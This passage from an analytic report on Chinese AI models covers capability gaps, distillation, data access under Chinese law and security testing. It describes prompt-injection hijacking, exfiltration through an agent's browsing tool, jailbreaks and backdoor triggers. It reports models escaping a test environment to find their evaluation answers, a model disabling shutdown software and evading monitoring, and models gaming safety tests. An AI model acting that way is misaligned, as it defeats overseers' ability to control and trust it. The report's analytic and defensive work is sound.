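| GLM-5.2 | AISI, on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, on new cyber ranges | Mythos 5 | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

Much of the variation in estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from the mix of tasks tested. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On ExploitBench, it scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5. These findings can both be right, because finding a vulnerability is easier than building a working exploit for it. A company that wants to scan its own code could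 reasonably treat the gap as close to zero, but in July that would have been a mistake for someone worried about automated attacks on browsers.

CAISI's eight-month figure is for April 2026. Z.ai and Moonshot have both released stronger models since then, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the current gap.

Estimates also differ in which American models they count. For its DeepSeek V4 Pro estimate, CAISI compared only publicly released models. AISI used Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. Counting restricted models can lengthen a gap but never shorten it, since a restricted model may have reached a given level before any public one did. Including them also brings an estimate closer to comparing what the two countries' laboratories can build, rather than what ordinary customers can buy.

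In the capability tests, CAISI and AISI also used American models without their outer safeguards, the filters that companies put around a model to block dangerous requests. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates the American advantage for an ordinary user. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, the leading American models declined to help, so its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

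Ten attempts are too few to show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, with three successes, is better than Mythos 5, with two. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The difference between none of 41 and 20 of 41 is much too big to be luck, but all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score in the joint report is based on that benchmark alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, so differences of a few points mean little.

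AISI adds that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods for them. A Chinese company or a determined hacker would have more reason to do that tuning. Four to seven months is a fair summary of the gap in cyber ability. The evidence on the overall gap is older, since CAISI's last published figure is for June.

### What a gap in months is good for

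The gap is most useful as a measure of warning time. If only a few trusted users have a model that can break into company networks, defenders have time to find and fix the flaws before an open-weight model catches up. Fasano and colleagues say that selected defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and that the head start lasted about four months.

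The two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest network by early December 2026. As a rough forecast, an open-weight model should do the same by about July 2027 if the gap stays within seven months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects that open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier in 2027, as Martin reported. If no open-weight model has done so by the end of that year, the forecast will have been wrong about the trend.

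Forecasts like this are fragile because progress comes in jumps. AISI warned in July that a four-to-seven-month gap did not mean open-weight models would repeat the large leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. GLM-5.3 came out a month later, and Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, reports exploitation scores more than double those of GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, so the whole improvement came from extra training in the two months between them. An analyst extending the trend in CAISI's earlier scores would not have predicted this improvement.

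The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, and in the eight months after GPT-5 came out, the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points, which means about fourteen times the odds of success. If American companies sped up and Chinese ones stayed eight months behind, the difference in ability would grow, and if progress slowed, it would shrink.

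The gap hardly matters for some decisions. A criminal needs a model that is good enough, and the best one may be no more useful to him. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed seven times in ten on AISI's small network, but each successful attack cost only about $42 to run, so an attacker could try again. A start-up choosing a model will similarly ask whether it can do the job and what it costs. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025, the cost comparison had favored an American model.

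Release dates are also an imperfect guide to what laboratories have, because the published gap measures the time between two public launches. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real American lead is larger than the published gap, and if they release them sooner, it is smaller. Analysts cannot tell from benchmarks which is the case. Secret collection could help the agencies learn about unreleased Chinese models, and American companies could tell them about their own.

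### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, makes it harder to forecast the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese companies made most of their progress this way, they would tend to stay a few months behind, since someone else has to build the stronger model first. American companies could also slow them down by detecting and blocking distillation. If most of the progress came from their own research, blocking distillation would do little to slow them, and they might eventually take the lead.

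In their joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI concluded that Chinese companies depend on distilling American models. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Many developers distill their own large models into smaller ones, but the agencies object to Chinese companies extracting capabilities that American firms restrict.

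Their evidence that the practice is widespread looks fairly good. According to CyberScoop, they described systems that route millions of requests to American models through different accounts and platforms. MeriTalk adds that the companies spread the traffic over model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (resellers that offer many models through one connection) to make it harder to detect. American providers can see at least part of this in their own records. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, though both have a commercial interest in making them.

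The evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese progress is much weaker. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred its importance to China's AI industrial policy from the scale of the activity since 2024. That scale shows that the companies find distillation worthwhile, but not how much worse their models would be without it. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens, so the billions of distilled tokens could be only a tiny part of the total. But a small amount of well-chosen material can still matter a great deal later in training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

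China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations that American officials made in the spring. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, it said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The statement is too general to help an analyst because it does not address any of the traffic that American companies say they recorded.

American officials disagree about how far distillation can take a company. In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Chinese entities of distillation on an industrial scale. But he wrote that they could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold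 up as American companies got better at stopping the practice. If he is right, an advantage gained this way is partly superficial and could fade. The three security agencies treated distillation as a foundation of the Chinese industry. Distillation could be both central to the companies' plans and a poor substitute for original research, but the two views lead to different forecasts.

In 2025 the House select committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had created R1 by unlawfully distilling OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quoted this in testimony to the committee and added that the model underneath R1 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. That suggests distillation, but a model trained on ordinary web pages could do the same, because the web contains so much text written by ChatGPT. Graphistry's researchers suggested that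 GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They offered no proof, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about it. If the researchers are right, Z.ai copied only part of what those models can do, because GLM-5.2 scored well below both of them on PortBench and ExploitBench.

The Decoder, a technology news site, proposed that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did well on standard benchmarks but badly at building cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's answers would collect very few examples of that skill. The July results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot had not yet trained its model much on a difficult kind of task.

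Chinese developers seem able to build skills that American companies try to withhold. Z.ai said it had improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, which requires no answers from an American model. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, even though Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and monitors its use. This evidence is far from conclusive, since Z.ai was describing its own training, and a company could have got around American companies' filters or copied more general reasoning skills that also help with hacking. But it counts against the view that Chinese models can only be as good as the answers their developers copy.

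The countermeasures the agencies recommended to American companies could provide a better test. If the companies carry them out well and distillation is as important as the agencies think, Chinese models released in the second half of 2027 should fall further behind, most of all in the skills that American products openly offer. If the gap stays at four to seven months, either the countermeasures failed or Chinese developers did not need the copied answers very much. To tell which, analysts would need the American companies' records to check whether the suspicious traffic had stopped.

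## Assessing what data Chinese companies and the state can obtain

The risk to a user's data depends mostly on who runs the model. US officials have published a good deal about what Chinese law lets the state demand and what Chinese apps collect, but no US agency appears to have published a case in which Chinese intelligence obtained an American's chats from an AI company.

### What leaves the user's control

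Encryption protects prompts and files on their way to a hosted service, but the company has to decrypt them to run the model. The company also gets account details and information about the user's device and network. DeepSeek says it keeps user data on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China", as quoted by Fortune (2025).

Privacy policies are an imperfect guide to what an app collects. DeepSeek's policy once listed users' typing patterns and rhythms. The company later told South Korean officials that it had never collected them and had added the clause too early, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

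An agent connected to a hosted model can send it far more data than a person typing into a chat window, because the software around the model adds files, emails and command results to each prompt. A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix one bug might send dozens of files, including one that contains a password. *Red Lines* reports that in March 2026 millions of people in China connected OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, to Qwen and other Chinese models. Anyone who connects an agent to a model through the developer's own interface gives that developer whatever the agent reads.

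How long a third-party host keeps prompts and files depends on its contract with the customer and the law where it operates. Customers should also check where their requests go, because some resellers send each one to whichever provider is cheapest or fastest, which may be the Chinese developer itself.

A self-hosted model does not send data to its developer on its own. A separate program combines the weights with the user's text to calculate a reply, and that calculation cannot open a network connection. Andrew Lohn, a Georgetown University researcher, told a congressional commission that this is why even major American companies use Chinese models. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he writes that they would rather run a model on their own servers than send sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

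Unlike the weights, any program code that comes with the model can read every file that the user's account can read, and send it elsewhere. An agent with web access can also leak data without any malicious code. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the agent reads it, and the model uses its browsing tool to open an address on the attacker's server that has confidential text written into it. The server then records the address. A company can prevent most of this by blocking outgoing connections except to addresses it has approved, and it can record the traffic to check for leaks.

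Self-hosting also leaves the user's records open to ordinary hacking, which requires no help from the model's developer. Lohn warned that people are building "memory palaces", stores of everything they have told their AI systems, in formats that are easy to steal.

### What Chinese law can compel

The law American officials cite most is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 obliges organizations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. According to the English summary on China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020), intelligence agencies may also require any organization or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation". The law does not define "necessary". Tanner called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (2017).

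Other laws concern data more directly. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, once officials have completed an approval process. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which is part of ODNI, said in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a leaflet for American businesses, that this law expands the state's access to data held in China. The leaflet also notes that Beijing can use the law to refuse foreign governments' requests for data.

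David Newman, then a senior Justice Department official, argued in a sworn statement for the TikTok litigation that five of China's security laws together let the Chinese government obtain sensitive personal data from Chinese companies. The parties reprinted the statement in the *Joint Appendix* (2024), the evidence they filed with the Supreme Court. Newman added that all five laws forbid people to reveal that officials have asked for help. The fact that no Chinese AI company has disclosed such a request is therefore weak evidence that none has received one.

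American officials sometimes read these laws differently. Newman wrote that the Cybersecurity Law requires Chinese companies to store their data in China. According to the NCSC, that rule applies to companies that run critical infrastructure, a term the law does not define. The NCSC's narrower reading is closer to the text, though the NCSC warns readers not to rely on its leaflet for legal analysis. China has since amended the law, and CSET (2025), a Georgetown research center, has translated the new version. The disagreement hardly affects DeepSeek's users, since the company keeps their data in China anyway. Still, the drafters of an estimate should have their own lawyers read the current Chinese text.

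The larger dispute is about what happens in practice. Republican congressman Michael Guest said in opening the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025) that China's laws let it force companies to hand over "any information or data". China's Foreign Ministry says the government has never asked companies to collect or store data illegally. That denial doesn't cover requests that are legal under Chinese law, which are the kind that worry Americans.

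The wording of the laws may matter less than either side suggests. Kevin Vorndran, an FBI counterintelligence official, wrote in the *Joint Appendix* that China controls parent companies by formal legal means and, "more frequently", through the informal business culture around them. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published on the Government of Canada's site, similarly describes the 2017 law as codifying existing practice. If they are right, a company that depends on officials' goodwill would find it hard to refuse even a request with no legal basis, and the practical limit on the state's access would be how much officials wanted the data.

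Several Chinese security laws are written to apply outside China, according to Carlsson (2025) in *Kinas underrättelselag*. Location still matters, because Chinese police can question an engineer in Hangzhou far more easily than one in Virginia. An American host with no staff, computers or business in China would have little reason to obey Chinese orders. One with employees there is more exposed, and the NCSC warns that the authorities may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms.

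### What investigators found at DeepSeek

The most detailed official findings come from South Korea, whose Personal Information Protection Commission began looking into DeepSeek in February 2025. Investigators detected the app sending data to servers of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, without telling users, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. DeepSeek also gave the commission documents about its overseas transfers.

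That April, the commission concluded that DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to three companies in China and one in the United States. One recipient, the ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider Volcano, received the text of users' prompts and device, network and app information, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that this did not require the prompts, which DeepSeek had stopped sending on 10 April.

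The commission estimated that DeepSeek might have improperly transferred the information of about 1.5 million users. The figure is probably too high, because it equals 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days. Someone who used the app every day for a month would be counted 30 times.

These findings are good evidence of undisclosed sharing between companies, but they aren't evidence of state collection, and the commission did not say they were. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and similar services also transfer data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to tell users or get their permission. DeepSeek accepted some of the commission's recommendations and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner found that DeepSeek had not shown that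 it protected Europeans' data in China to the standard EU law requires, but this does not show that Chinese officials had read any of the data.

The House select committee on China went much further in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek. According to Radio Free Asia, the committee said the company channels Americans' data directly to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Researchers at the security company Feroot had earlier found code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile. They saw no data go there when they tested logins from North America, but could not rule it out for other users. A connection to a state-owned network gives the state an opportunity to obtain data, but the committee would need evidence of what officials received to show that data goes directly to the Party.

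The opportunity to collect data is still worth taking seriously. Lohn testified that China siphons off data as it passes through its telecoms infrastructure. In February 2025, the security company NowSecure found that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some registration and device data without encryption, so anyone who controlled a network along the way could have read it.

A spy might not have needed DeepSeek's cooperation to obtain users' data. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz scanned DeepSeek's internet-facing systems and found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. It is unclear whether anyone else had already copied the contents, but the chats were evidently stored in readable form.

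The evidence from 2026 is mostly about what could happen. The think tank paper *Red Lines* said in June that Chinese AI systems create espionage vulnerabilities which China's security services are "uniquely positioned to exploit". The footnote to that claim in the summary cites a press release from two senators about Chinese hackers who use AI, and CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI showed that DeepSeek-based agents are easy to hijack, but any attacker who can get text in front of an agent can exploit that weakness, including a criminal gang.

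### The TikTok precedent

The TikTok case is the best public example of how American intelligence officials make their case about data risk. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued, and the government defended the law with three sworn statements from ODNI, the FBI and the Justice Department. Large parts of the public versions are blacked out.

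In the *Joint Appendix*, Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence, described two dangers. The first was that China could secretly manipulate what Americans see on TikTok. He wrote that the agencies had "no information" that it had done so on the American platform, but that statement does not cover the second danger, which concerned data. On data, he wrote only that there was "a risk" that China might coerce ByteDance or TikTok into giving it access, though he also described China's hostile activities in the United States, including data theft, as "not reliant on ByteDance and TikTok to date".

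The officials relied on other evidence to show capability and intent. Vorndran demonstrated capability by explaining that a user who lets TikTok see their contacts gives it names, job titles, photos and notes, even for people who have never used the app. Blackburn cited earlier thefts as evidence of intent. He wrote that Chinese intelligence services stole financial data on more than 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency and almost certainly took health data on nearly 80 million from an insurer.

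The clearest misuse on record happened inside ByteDance, which fired four internal auditors in 2022 for improperly tracking journalists through their internet addresses, according to a Forbes report that Newman cited. The incident shows that staff could access the data and were willing to abuse it, but not that the Chinese government asked them to.

The officials also argued that they might never find proof. Vorndran wrote that state misuse of a legitimate business activity would be difficult, "if not impossible", to detect. ByteDance had offered to store Americans' data with the US company Oracle, but some of it would still have gone to China for engineering and business purposes. Newman wrote that outside monitors could see the data leave but could not tell a legitimate transfer from a harmful one. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is hard for an analyst to have high confidence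 in a claim that no evidence could disprove.

In December 2024, an appeals court accepted both of the government's concerns in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg (2024). The following month, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law based on the data concern alone. TikTok did not seriously dispute what data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had more efficient ways to get what it wanted. The justices replied that courts must give "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and that even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get Americans' data, it was reasonable to infer that it might.

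The Court therefore decided whether Congress could act on the risk, but did not estimate how large the risk was. An NIE would have to estimate it, and its drafters could use classified evidence, which the Court declined to consider. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's refusal because the government had shown the evidence to the judges but not to TikTok's lawyers. The companies and outside experts who might correct a classified estimate would also be unable to see the evidence behind it.

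The justices also warned that a law aimed at any other company would need "a distinct inquiry", and chatbots differ from TikTok. Technical access is easier to show for DeepSeek, which stores data in China without an arrangement like TikTok's with Oracle. TikTok has far more American users and can learn about their contacts. A chatbot's users may reveal less about other people but much more about their own work, health and plans.

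TikTok has said that China has easier ways to obtain Americans' data. In a brief to the appeals court, Mueller, Edgar and colleagues (2024) argued that a ban would not reduce foreign access to the vast amount of American data available elsewhere. Lohn also testified that China buys compiled data from vendors. This argument is stronger for phone numbers and locations, which brokers sell readily, than for the questions an engineer asks a chatbot about an unfinished design.

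New evidence about TikTok may still emerge. In April 2026, the petitioners in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) asked the same appeals court to let them add allegations from a former TikTok employee. Analysts should treat these allegations as leads to check, since a court filing can include claims that no one has tested.

### Separating legal power, access and collection

Evidence about the state's legal power to obtain data would come from the laws and from how officials treat companies that resist. If a large Chinese technology company openly refused a request for foreigners' data and wasn't punished, analysts should doubt the broad reading of the law. Several such cases would be stronger evidence than any official denial.

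To assess technical access, the agencies would need to know how long a company keeps chats, who can search them and who holds the encryption keys. If DeepSeek deleted every chat after an hour, the state could learn little about last month's conversations, even with unlimited legal power to demand data. Removing users' names would protect them much less than deletion. Newman cited a 2019 study which found that 15 demographic attributes are enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, and a long chat history could easily contain that many.

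Proof of actual collection would be an official's request for users' chats, a copy of the chats in an intelligence agency's files, or a sign that someone had used them. Analysts should also distinguish bulk collection from a search for one person. Copying every American's chats would probably require a permanent connection or repeated large transfers, which a source inside the company might notice. Looking up one defense engineer might take one employee a few minutes. Finding no bulk transfers to the Chinese state would therefore be weak evidence against targeted requests.

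The agencies could also test whether anyone reads DeepSeek chats. They could paste a document containing the address of a server nobody else knows about into DeepSeek's app, and paste similar documents with different addresses into an American service and a self-hosted copy of the model. If only the first server received visitors, someone had probably read the DeepSeek chat. The visitor could be a company engineer, a contractor, a hacker or an intelligence officer, so the agencies would still need an intercepted message or a human source to connect the visit to the state. If nobody visited, the agencies would have learned little, because a Chinese intelligence officer has no reason to look up an unknown user's chats.

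## Testing for security weaknesses

A language model can have unintentional security weaknesses, and CAISI tests Chinese models for two of them. The first is hijacking, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads. The second is helping with dangerous requests that the model should refuse, sometimes only after a specially worded prompt called a jailbreak.

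Hijacking mostly harms the person or company using the agent, while jailbreaks mostly harm other people, because the user wants the dangerous answer. A hospital choosing a model therefore has little reason to worry about jailbreaks, since its staff are unlikely to ask for malware.

### How the tests work

Hijacking is possible because an agent receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as a single text. An instruction hidden in an email can be hard for the model to distinguish from one given by the user. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as a new form of an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

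CAISI's current test, HijackEval, uses a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers give the agent an ordinary office task and plant malicious instructions in one of those three places. They then count how often the agent carries out the attacker's task, wholly or in part.

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used four attacker tasks and 31 attacks from public sources. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, it found the best attack on one set of scenarios, then measured how well that attack worked on another set. A real attacker would also pick whatever works best on the target, and the fresh scenarios keep a lucky first result from inflating the score.

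Public attacks are a weak test on their own, since developers can train a model to resist them. CAISI demonstrated this on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and Britain's AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five attacker tasks, from 57% on one try to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. For later models, CAISI has used a program that keeps producing new attacks tailored to each one.

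For the simpler safeguard tests, CAISI uses a private set of 30 cyber requests. Each has an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, because an ordinary technical question could come from a defender as easily as from a criminal. The testers make each request plainly, then repeat it with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. They grade whether the model complied and how much relevant detail its answer contains, since a jailbroken model sometimes produces nothing useful.

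In a similar test with sensitive biology questions, graders check compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model could get a bad score for long, confident answers that are wrong.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

DeepSeek's models did very poorly in CAISI's first results, in September 2025. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents running on American models. That ratio does not show how high either rate was, since it would fit rates of 12% and 1% as well as 96% and 8%. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST.

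Those numbers are now out of date. GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of the public attacks hijacked it. Tailored attacks were more successful, but GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of them than the other Chinese open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because CAISI ran the tailored attacks on only one attacker task and one hiding place for the attack.

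GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench to work through step by step with software tools. CAISI suggests that the model's safeguards don't fully work when a request isn't openly malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

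### Results since July 2026

Most of the later evidence concerns safeguards rather than hijacking. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. They ran only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 in several layers, by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). About six weeks later, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for a competitor, so it would be useful for CAISI or AISI to repeat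 the tests, but the result resembles what the two institutes found with Kimi K3.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But during long tasks, the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. Because the group is Chinese, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a Chinese product.

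Good results on safety tests are becoming harder to trust. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognizes a simulated office might behave better there than in a real one, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it.

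### Bare weights and protected services

In the July tests of hijacking and safeguards, unlike in the capability tests, CAISI ran the American models (three versions of Claude Opus, and GPT-5.5) as the public gets them, with any filters their companies add. It ran the Chinese models as bare weights.

This is a fair comparison for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 itself or pay for Claude, because those are the two products it would get. It is less useful for explaining why the American models did better. If their advantage comes mostly from filters, a buyer could recover some of it by adding filters to GLM-5.2. The buyer could do much less if the advantage comes from how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models. CAISI could find out which explanation is right by also testing the American models without their filters and the Chinese models with a standard set of filters.

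A hospital that must keep its records on its own computers can't download Claude, so it needs a comparison with American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss instead. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation and ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. But NIST's announcement gives one figure for all the American models, and the American models in the 2026 security tests were all closed.

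The results may not apply to the Chinese developers' own services or to third-party hosts, which CAISI did not test. The best evidence on DeepSeek's service comes from *Security Stress Test*, for which researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official programming interface. Their three methods required little expertise and succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, so any extra protection on DeepSeek's service was doing very little against jailbreaks. They also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Z.ai's service might resist jailbreaks better, and these attacks did not test for hijacking.

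An open-weight model's safeguard scores hardly matter to a determined criminal, because anyone who has the weights can remove its trained tendency to refuse. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models it tested.

Z.ai said it would restrict GLM-5.3's sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company can enforce that rule and screen requests on its own service, but it cannot supervise downloaded copies.

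Resistance to hijacking is more likely to remain after a model is downloaded. The attacker is a stranger who emails someone else's agent and cannot alter the model's weights, and the agent's owner has no reason to weaken its resistance. If GLM-5.2 resists hijacking in CAISI's workspace, a company that runs an unaltered copy should get much the same protection.

Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because American models would not help it deal with a break-in, and GLM-5.2's looser safeguards were an advantage in that case.

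### What a buyer can fix

An organization that runs a model itself takes over the provider's security work, including access controls, logging, monitoring and attack testing, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. The most effective step is probably to limit what an AI agent can do. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to read email and arrange appointments. If the agent cannot open patient files, run programs or write to addresses outside the clinic, an attacker who hijacks it gains very little. The clinic can also require a staff member to approve any action that is hard to undo.

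F5, a company that sells security products, advises buyers who download a model to verify where it came from, keep to a trusted version, scan all the files and try the model in isolation first. It also recommends file formats that hold only data, because some older formats can run code when opened. Keeping to one version also means that earlier test results still apply. But that version's known weaknesses remain until the buyer replaces it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can improve its filters quickly.

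Buyers can also test their own systems with AgentDojo, a free set of hijacking tests from researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. CAISI has published its improvements to the tests. Buyers should look at the result for each attacker task as well as the average, because an agent that sometimes runs a malicious program could give the attacker control of the computer, which is much worse than sometimes sending a harmless email to a stranger.

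No buyer can yet remove AI agents' underlying vulnerability to hijacking. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The choice of model still matters, because the models differed sharply in how often they failed. Attacks that worked on the tougher models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that picks a weak model is therefore exposed to attacks that criminals developed against tougher models.

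Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent misuse of the actions it needs for its job. The clinic's agent has to be able to cancel appointments, so an attacker may be able to trick it into canceling them.

### Why weakness is not evidence of sabotage

Ordinary neglect could explain all these results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more in private, and the count includes old models. But the low rate is consistent with an industry that competes on ability and price and gives security less attention. Z.ai published no results on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

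American models also have serious failures, and no one suspects that these are deliberate. CAISI's specialists hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of trials. Two OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face break-in after escaping from a test environment to look for the answers to their own evaluation, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported.

A general weakness would also be a poor means of sabotage, since Chinese companies that run the same weights are just as exposed as American ones. Analysts should suspect intent if a developer fixed a known flaw only in the copies it gave to Chinese customers, or if analysts found a message telling its engineers to leave the flaw alone. A high hijacking rate is a good reason to keep a model away from sensitive work, whatever the cause, but it should not raise the estimated likelihood of sabotage by much.

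## Looking for deliberately planted behaviour

A backdoor would suit a saboteur better than a general weakness, because usually only someone who knows the trigger can activate it. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, ODNI's research agency, gives the example of software that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing. An enemy could train it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian while still classifying everyone else correctly.

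Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of a Chinese developer planting a backdoor in a model it released. But experiments have shown that backdoors take few resources to plant and are hard to find, so the lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring.

### How a backdoor could get in

Someone could plant a backdoor in the text a model first learns from, much of which comes from the web, or in the smaller sets of examples its developer uses in later training. They could also download the finished weights, train them a little further and upload the altered copy under a similar name.

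Who could plant a backdoor depends on the stage at which it is planted. Anyone who publishes web pages, including a criminal with no connection to China, might get text into a company's training data. Tampering with the later training usually takes an insider. Anyone with an account on a download site can post an altered copy of the model, but a buyer can rule this out by checking that the file's digital fingerprint matches the developer's original. That check won't detect a backdoor that was already in the original.

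Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malicious code in a model's files as a separate and better understood problem, since ordinary malware scanners look for it. Those scanners cannot find a behavior that the model has learned.

The source code of a sabotaged program would contain a readable instruction, such as "if the customer is the US Navy, skip the password check". A model's weights contain no such line; they are billions of numbers, each of which can affect many unrelated answers, and nobody knows how to translate them reliably into rules.

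Even knowing the trigger may not help much in finding a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an IARPA research program, describes how specialists examined a small model with a known trigger, the word "playfully". They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, and looked for features that responded to the trigger. The trigger changed the pattern of features, but so did harmless text, and they could not conclude that they had found the backdoor.

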